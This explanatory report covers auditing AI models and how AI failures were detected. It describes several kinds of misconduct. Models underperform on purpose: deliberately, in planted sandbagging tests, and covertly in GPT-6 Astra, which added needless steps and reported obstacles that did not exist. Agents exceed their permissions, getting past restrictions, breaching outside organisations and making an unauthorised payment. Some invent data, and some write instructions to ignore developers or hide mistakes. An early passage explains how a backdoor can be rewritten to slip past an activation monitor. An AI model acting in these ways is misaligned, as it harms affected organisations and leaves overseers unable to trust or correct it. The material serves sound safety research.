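Searching a model's internals for anything unusual doesn't require naming the flaw first, but it can fail even in a tiny system. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a logical formula with a backdoor that responds to exactly one input. With 20 yes-or-no variables, that is one input in about a million. If the formula is written in the obvious way, one part of it switches on for only about one random input in 500,000, so a monitor would detect the change. But the formula can be rewritten so that every operation receives every combination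 of values for at least one random input in eight. A monitor that observed every step of the calculation would then detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived.

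## Blind audits of models with planted flaws

When auditors examine a real model, nobody knows how many flaws they missed. If they find four problems in the coding agent, it could have five in total or fifty. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know the flaws in advance, so they plant flaws in models and see whether people or AI agents can find them.

An auditing game is an experiment of this kind. It usually has five steps:

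1. Planting: one group, the red team, trains a flaw into a model and checks that the model shows it. The red team may also prepare harmless models as decoys.
2. Blinding: a second group, the blue team, receives the models but learns nothing about how the red team made them.
3. Tools: the rules state what the blue team may use, from a chat window to the weights or the training data.
4. Time limit: the blue team has a fixed number of hours, as a real auditor would.
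5. Scoring: the blue team gives its conclusions, and a referee compares them with the truth.

A blue team that calls every model flawed will never miss a flaw, so a game needs decoys to measure false alarms.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposed testing auditing methods with blind auditing games. The researchers gave a model a hidden objective, reward hacking, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is weak evidence about the detection rate, because even if a method worked only a quarter of the time, at least three of four teams would succeed in about 5% of such games. The game also had no decoys.

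People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each audit with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat it and compare how much each tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game. It could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its early ideas. Running many agents at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

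The data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning, which suggests an agent that could only query the model would rarely have won. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might win less often at an unfamiliar game.

### Telling sandbagging from inability

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards each model needs. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on these tests could reach the public with too few safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model may also underperform by accident, for example after a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only hides it.

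A single wrong answer looks the same whether a model can't answer or won't. Psychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss, so they look for scores too low to be explained by guessing. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right. A guesser would score 12 or lower only about once in 1,000 tests, so a person who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

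*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for below-chance scores in small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers, which is a poor way to score below chance. A model that sandbags only moderately would also pass the test, because its score would stay above the 25 percent expected by chance.

Asking the model directly isn't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered yes to three, claiming among other things that its developer had trained it to imitate a weaker model. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes to six. Three other models made no false confessions.

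### A game with five models

Taylor and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a more thorough test. Their red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Each sandbagger performed better when its input contained a secret password, which confirmed that it had the ability. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be harmless.

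In the first phase of the game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model.

| Model | What it did | Blue team's estimate before training access | Estimate after |
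|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right about only one model, Oak. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The team's estimates may be more extreme than its real opinions, because the rules rewarded confidence.

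Reading transcripts did little to expose Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. It also cast suspicion on harmless models. An AI tool that reviewed Baobab's answers flagged its score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half. The team was wary of Yew partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was the same model the team was using as a harmless comparison, but they expected something more capable and thought its weakness meant it was hiding its ability.

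The team relied most on prompting. It tried many instructions, expecting a sandbagger's score to jump when one of them brought out its hidden ability. But harmless models often improved as much, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. Cedar improved less than Yew.

The team got better evidence from activations. It trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team could not find a way to correct for this. It didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, so it cleared Cedar despite the evidence against it.

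Training access changed the result for Cedar. The team trained Cedar on a stronger model's correct worked answer to one question Cedar had got wrong, then reran the whole test, and Cedar's scores rose sharply. But the team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test, and it lowered its estimate for Oak. The researchers later tried it on Oak, already knowing the answer, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. The team was right about two of the five models.

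More time would not have removed every false alarm. Training on one answer also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, and did the same for the comparison model on a reasoning test. At tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game it had seen.

Other methods did worse. Training on one kind of task revealed Cedar's ability on others, but had almost no effect on Oak's hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't improve either sandbagger. After the game, the researchers added random noise to the weights to see whether it would disrupt the sandbagging. On average, the best score with noise was 9% above the original on tasks where a model sandbagged, and 4% above it on tasks where the model performed well. That difference is too small and inconsistent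 to identify a sandbagger.

Sandbagging was therefore easier to remove than to detect. Training on one correct answer restored both sandbaggers' full ability. A developer who only needs to know how capable a model is can use the higher score without working out why it rose. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, but it requires correct answers to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research. A model that resists training might also perform well during training, then sandbag again on other tasks.

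In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team found one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms about three harmless models, which had no distracting quirks. So the failures in the main game may reflect the red team's determination more than the difficulty of detecting sandbagging in general. One blue team and ten models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

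To address the problem of small samples, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama-3.3-70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and made four models with each. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from examples of it. The researchers also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using a weaker method for some models in each half and a stronger one for the rest.

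An AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then chatted with each model and submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers gave the investigator one extra tool at a time and repeated each audit 16 times, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
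| User sampling, with prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the conversation format. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. All three require only the ability to query the model. They helped when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results, but not when the investigator had to think of the prompts itself.

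User sampling worked well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When this model wrote user messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator noticed this, made the same claim in conversation and saw the model's behaviour change. With user sampling, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of this model and 14 of 16 of another, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

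Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The rate was 22.2% for models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training, and for these models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

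Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest models, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. One such tool, honesty steering, adds a vector to the activations to make the model more truthful. It made the results worse because the altered model often produced false confessions. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a redesigned version succeeded in 83% to 91% of audits of models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. The earlier result was therefore partly due to the original tool, and is weak evidence against the value of access to activations.

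An auditor can also exploit subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated data. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used the 14 AuditBench models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They trained fresh copies of the original Llama model on these models' answers to ordinary questions. When asked directly, the copies admitted the planted behaviour up to 65% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the AuditBench models. An AI auditor that read only three answers identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the AuditBench models.

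The copies seem to have learned the behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. The gain was much smaller when the copy started from a different base model, or when the suspect model had the stronger training against confession. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the process with an ordinary model to check for false confessions. The resulting copy confessed at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviours, and up to 16.5% of the time for the other two.

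### From evidence to a conclusion

A tool may produce enough evidence to identify a planted behaviour, but the auditor can still miss it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they had an AI judge check whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour, then looked at whether the auditor succeeded with the same tool.

In two-thirds of the audits that offered basic text completion, the investigator never used it. In other cases, the investigator saw the evidence but misread it. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this, but the investigator called it sycophancy. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool that reads activations picked up ideas related to programming competitions, but the investigator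 then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never thought of the specific cheat.

Evidence can also get lost in a summary. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, in which an AI auditor working alone exposed one of three models that sabotaged work at Anthropic. The experiment also included two harmless models. The auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but its overall reports on two of the saboteurs left it out. The average scores did not help, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways more often than Anthropic's released models.

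A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. These results are encouraging, but an audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Anthropic also hadn't trained these models to hide what they were doing, and some wrote in their reasoning that they aimed to commit sabotage.

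That experiment used Anthropic's internal version of Petri, which has an AI agent hold many test conversations with a model and score them. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first public tests covered 14 leading models and found deception, among other problems. Those models had no planted flaws to check against, so nobody knows what the tests missed. An earlier Anthropic agent of the same type found seven of ten planted flaws, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

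Later versions of Petri are meant to make its conversations harder to recognise as tests. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* describes an add-on that uses the instructions and surrounding software a model would have in real use.

### How much access helped

| Study | Auditor's access | Planted flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Human teams with auditing tools | 3 of 4 teams found the flaw | No harmless models |
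| Anthropic, same game | Chat, training data, interpretability tools | 13% for one agent, 42% for many combined | No harmless models |
| Taylor and colleagues, trial | Queries | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Queries and activations | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Fine-tuning as well | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | Queries | 35.5% | No harmless models |
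| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Queries with AI-written prompts | 58.0% | No harmless models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Transcripts from an AI auditor, read by a person | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the flaws and the scoring differ. The value of access seems to depend on the type of flaw. Most AuditBench behaviours show up in conversation if the auditor finds the right subject, so asking many varied questions helps a lot. Cedar's sandbagging was almost invisible in its answers, and fine-tuning exposed it more effectively than prompting did. Auditors in AuditBench could not fine-tune the models or search the training data, so its results don't measure the value of either.

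The measured benefit of deeper access also depends on whether the auditor can use it. The blue team could read Cedar's activations but didn't trust what it saw, and with more time it could have exposed Oak by fine-tuning. An outside evaluator with broad access and a short deadline could have the same problem.

### Planted flaws and real ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually add them in a short burst of training on a narrow subject, which can leave clear traces in a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually over months of varied training may be more diffuse. The sandbagging models' abilities might also have been unusually easy to restore, because the models followed a simple password rule. A model that sandbagged to pursue a goal might adapt to the auditor's methods. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing test model reliably uses strategy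 to evade audits.

In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find. Red teams choose behaviours and tests they expect to defeat the auditors, whereas nobody designed the coding agent's false reports to survive an audit. The red team also trained the sandbaggers to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that had to work out when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it.

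Some planted flaws may be very weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary copy of Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary copy. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that each of their 56 main models, based on Llama, showed its behaviour more than a copy not trained to show it, but that is a weaker test. If a behaviour is very weak, the score overstates how much an auditor missed by not reporting it.

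Auditors in a game also know that there is probably something to find. In AuditBench there always was, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. With a real model, each wrong guess could waste days of a developer's work.

False alarms are a bigger problem when fewer than two in five models are flawed, the proportion in the sandbagging game, just as they are when few agent logs contain misbehaviour. Auditors of real models may also stop looking sooner, because nobody has told them there is a flaw left to find.

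## How real failures came to light

No independent judge keeps a record of real failures, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of several from 2025 and 2026. Readers can use the dates to estimate how long each failure lasted before someone recognised it.

### Failures that users noticed

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively.

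OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the update generally did well on standard tests of behaviour, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it. The problem was clear three days after the rollout began, and the next day OpenAI started to restore the previous version.

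The user trial may have missed the problem for the same reason that training caused it. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of rating. These ratings can favour agreeable answers because people who enjoy flattery tend to give it a thumbs-up.

Anthropic's users also noticed a failure before the company's tests detected it, but the company took weeks to confirm it. Three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse in August and September 2025. The first, on August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Users started complaining within days, but according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

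Changes on August 25 and 26 introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the model skip the most probable next word. On August 29, a routine change increased the share of requests sent to the wrong servers, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The complaints were confusing because each bug had different symptoms and affected different users. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and began fixing the bugs on September 2.

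Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An average score can also easily hide a fault like the first one. Suppose a misrouted request has a 60% chance of a correct answer, compared with 80% normally. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points (0.8% of the 20-point difference). On a test of 10,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.4 points, so the fall would not stand out.

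An affected user could still notice, because the system tended to send that person's follow-up questions to the same wrong server. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

In August 2026, OpenAI's own researchers noticed a problem while using its model GPT-6 Astra. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that OpenAI first became aware on August 20 that the model was quietly doing less than researchers asked on safety projects. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days until he switched to another model.

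According to OpenAI's report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's monitoring programs had not flagged Astra's underperformance as misbehaviour, and in most of these sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. So OpenAI built a test from pairs of technically identical programming tasks. Names and comments in the code presented one task in each pair as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the others. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

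OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as a strategy. The company's simplest explanation is excessive caution, which fits the finding that telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. But a researcher with no other model to compare Astra with might reasonably have concluded that the project was just difficult.

### Failures in internal use and testing

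Many of the failures disclosed in 2026 involved models that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Its pre-deployment evaluations missed several kinds of failure that staff later saw during limited, monitored internal use. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, after spending an hour finding a way past restrictions meant to prevent this.

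Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, so a test designed around those models could easily miss what a more persistent one would do. Checks on single actions also missed some failures, because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. OpenAI paused access after incidents of this kind but does not say when it first saw them, so the delay before the pause is unknown.

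The attack on Hugging Face grew out of behaviour that some OpenAI staff had already seen. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

- May 12: during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal system. Agents went on to use the system as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended.
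- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- June 27: a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to agents using the message board, and decided that the test they were taking did not need to stop.
- July 4 to 8: the agents' activity caused an outage. Engineers rebuilt the system and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not know how the agents had been communicating.
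- July 11 to 13: agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- July 19: a new security alert prompted a wider investigation at OpenAI.
- July 20: OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI staff had therefore observed part of the problem about six weeks before the attack. Reporting, the third of the six steps from failure to repair, broke down when the information did not reach the people who decided whether to resume testing. The June alert reached people who could have acted, but they underestimated the seriousness of the activity. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

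The attack took place during a cybersecurity test that measured whether the agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Such a test does not establish whether a model will stay within its permitted targets. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to make the connection. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

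### Failures found in old records

In the weeks after the attack, developers looked for similar cases in their records. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins described earlier. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the oldest of the tests to April, more than two months before the search. According to a commentary in SC Media, two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything before it told them.

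OpenAI also found older cases. Its agents accessed a Medicare portal on June 18, but the company learned of this only in August and reported it on September 10. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that on June 26 a model made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet to complete a task, and that OpenAI discovered this in September. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of which had happened in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them.

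An automated grader had already examined one of the June cases, in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. The model's written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether the download was ethical.

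Some cases came to light sooner. On May 15, an internal model looking for revenue data used access keys without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it invented them and claimed they came from the website the user had asked for. OpenAI discovered this ten days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. In another case, on July 18, a model wrote instructions into its working summaries, including one telling the next copy of itself to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this case after 22 days.

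Outsiders can also uncover a failure that the developer already knew about but had not disclosed. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already described publicly.

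### A failure that internal tests caught

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

By then OpenAI had seen several models exceed their authority, so it knew to test for this. The case is good evidence that internal tests can catch a known kind of failure, and that a developer will sometimes delay a release because of the results. It is weaker evidence that such tests can catch unfamiliar failures, such as those of the long-horizon model.

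A poor test result does not always stop a release. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it acknowledged in the system card that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work.

### How long detection took

The table shows the time from when each failure began to when the developer recognised it. Where an account gives only a month, the table gives a range.

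| Failure | Began | Developer recognised it | Time taken | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority | Before release | September 2026 or earlier | Found before release | OpenAI's internal tests |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 27 | 3 days | Some expert testers, then users |
| Claude's stray characters | August 25, 2025 | By September 2 | Up to 8 days | Users |
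| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20 | 9 days | Hugging Face |
| Invented revenue figures | May 15, 2026 | May 25 | 10 days | OpenAI |
| Instructions hidden in summaries | July 18, 2026 | August 9 | 22 days | OpenAI |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Late August to early September | 3 to 4 weeks | Users |
| Medicare portal access | June 18, 2026 | August | 6 to 11 weeks | OpenAI |
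| Agents' message board | May 12, 2026 | July 19 to 20 | 10 weeks | An OpenAI team, after 2 weeks |
| Cryptocurrency payment | June 26, 2026 | September | 10 to 14 weeks | OpenAI |
| Claude models in real organisations' systems | From April 2026 | By July 30 | Up to 4 months | Anthropic |

The date of recognition is partly a matter of judgement. For the message board, the table uses the date when OpenAI understood what the board meant. Using the date of the first sighting instead would cut the delay from ten weeks to two, but nobody acted on that sighting in a way that prevented the attack.

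The delay between detecting a failure and telling the public varies. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, but published its account of Astra's underperformance on November 4, eleven weeks after researchers noticed it. A failure can also continue after it is detected. In a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape from a training environment within minutes on September 20, but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

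### Who notices which failures

Users tend to notice a failure when it appears in the answers they read and they have something to compare them with. GPT-4o's users knew how the model had behaved the previous week, and the researcher with the stalled project could try another model. Users are much less likely to work out the cause. Anthropic's users could tell that Claude had got worse, but they couldn't have known that three separate bugs had caused it.

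Users also miss problems in their own conversations. OpenAI used AI models to review conversations in which users' mood had worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Users had described some of the problems explicitly, and changes in their tone hinted at others, but some appeared imperceptible to people. Ordinary users also can't report the failures of a model that is still in training, because they never see it.

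An outside organisation may notice an intrusion if it monitors its systems closely, as Hugging Face did. Two of the organisations that Claude models entered did not notice, and the wiki had hardly any active editors. By October 1, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). It is unclear from that total how many already knew.

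Only the developer's logs are likely to expose a failure in how a model reached its result. The model that spent someone else's cryptocurrency had questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission, but someone who saw only the completed task would have had no reason to suspect anything. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find some historical data and proposed in its working summary to invent plausible values and admit it only if the user asked. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training that model.

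The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%. Astra may have concealed less, or it may have written less about what it was concealing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. But the logs still contain its actions.

Logged failures can also go unnoticed. Evidence of the June payment was available from the day it happened, but OpenAI didn't find it until September. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from reinforcement learning and evaluations, which should shorten such delays when the monitor recognises the behaviour.

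Some failures are found only after a later incident gives people a reason to search. OpenAI used findings from the Hugging Face investigation to improve its monitor's detection of the same types of behaviour, then ran the monitor on older training records. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without authorisation during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. This kind of search works best for failures that resemble the one that prompted it. Astra's underperformance would be harder to find this way because most of the sessions contained no explicit decision to underperform.

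### Failures missing from the table

The table can include only failures discovered before it was compiled, so its delays are probably shorter than those for failures in general. If half of a group of failures take a week to discover and the other half take a year, a table compiled six months after they began would include only the first half and show an average delay of one week. The true average is about six months. Failures that nobody ever discovers would be missing however late the table was compiled.

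The same effect makes recent months hard to interpret. A table compiled in October 2026 could include a failure that began in September only if someone found it within weeks. OpenAI's cases are concentrated in May and June, perhaps because its models behaved worse then or because its staff have searched those months more thoroughly. An outside report was limited in a similar way. As Fortune notes, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, so their analysis could not cover most of the period in which the message board developed.

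Developers also know about failures they have not published. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of its agents but had publicly reported 27. If those figures are right and count the same kinds of event, about two-thirds of the cases were missing from the public record. No court has tested the allegations, and not all of the cases were successful attacks. When OpenAI published six reports in September, it warned that individual cases do not measure how often its models misbehave.

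Successful tests are probably under-reported as well. A developer that finds and removes a flaw during training may have no reason to announce it, and the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. So the table can't show what proportion of failures internal tests catch, or whether users find more than monitoring does.

The table also doesn't show which company's models fail most. OpenAI accounts for most of the rows, but it has also published many dated reports about its own agents. A developer that kept no logs, or never searched them, might not appear at all.

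## Whether public scrutiny finds what developers miss

Researchers found posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki by reading the public website, without access to the company's models or records. Many people argue that outsiders would find much more if developers published their models.

The argument comes from open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and share. It has five premises:

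1. Many people will look at the system.
2. They can see the parts that matter.
3. They will recognise a fault when they see one.
4. They will report it to someone who can act on it.
5. Someone can then repair it.

### Enough eyeballs

Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, gave the argument its best-known form: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He drew on the history of Linux, a free operating system that many programmers develop together over the internet, and named the claim Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started the project. He states it more carefully in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, where he says that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

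Often one person finds a problem and another understands it. Linus Torvalds made this point to Eric Raymond, and said that finding the problem is "the bigger challenge".

The formula for rare failures also shows why extra reviewers should help. If 100 reviewers each have a 5% chance of finding a fault, and their chances are independent, at least one will find it 99.4% of the time. But suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding half of the faults and no chance of finding the other half. The average chance is still 5%, yet 100 reviewers will find only about half of the faults, and another 1,000 would find almost no more.

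Raymond answers that each reviewer brings slightly different skills and tools, so a bug that is hard for most of them may be easy for one. He also points out that volunteers select themselves, and someone who has learned how a program works and written a plausible fix probably has something useful to offer. Reviewers can still share blind spots, as some of the auditors did in the study by Shenoy and colleagues.

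Raymond's main evidence was that Linux worked. He argued that if Linus's Law were false, a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That is reasonable evidence about bugs that disturb users, because users complain about them. It is much weaker evidence about security flaws, which may cause no trouble until an attacker uses them.

### Two faults in public code

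OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections to websites. In 2011, a German graduate student volunteering on the project wrote a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its length, and the second sends the message back. The code did not check that the length was correct, so an attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, including passwords or secret keys.

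One of OpenSSL's core developers reviewed the change that introduced the Heartbleed flaw, missed the flaw and approved the change. The project released the feature on March 14, 2012, and Neel Mehta, of Google's security team, found the flaw on March 21, 2014. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, writes that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free, but nobody took the time to review the code after its release. The mistake looks obvious in hindsight, and the fix was a simple length check, but the premise that many people would look at the public code was false.

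Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable to Heartbleed at first. Wheeler, in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, describes a breach at an American hospital company that began with the flaw and affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

Attackers may also have missed Heartbleed before its disclosure on April 7, 2014. Durumeric and colleagues searched network traffic recorded at four sites and found no earlier attempt to exploit it. Attempts began within a day of the disclosure and eventually came from almost 700 sources. However, four sites cannot represent the whole internet, and a careful attacker might have avoided them.

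Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently found Heartbleed on April 2, 12 days after Mehta did. If both discoveries had come at random times in the two years after the bug's release, they would have fallen within 12 days of each other only about 3% of the time. The timing may have been luck, or attention to this kind of code may have risen. If attention had risen, the number of people who could look matters less than when they decide to.

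Durumeric and colleagues discovered a subtle failure in the scanner they used to measure the damage. It recorded a server as safe whenever the test timed out, much as the invented coding agent reports a skipped test as a pass. They estimate that this gave the wrong result for 6.5% to 10.5% of servers.

Ten years later, someone planted a backdoor in XZ, a free package for compressing files that many versions of Linux include. The backdoor threatened SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to computers remotely. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the affected versions came out in late February and on March 9, 2024. Andres Freund disclosed the backdoor on March 29, about five weeks after the first affected version came out.

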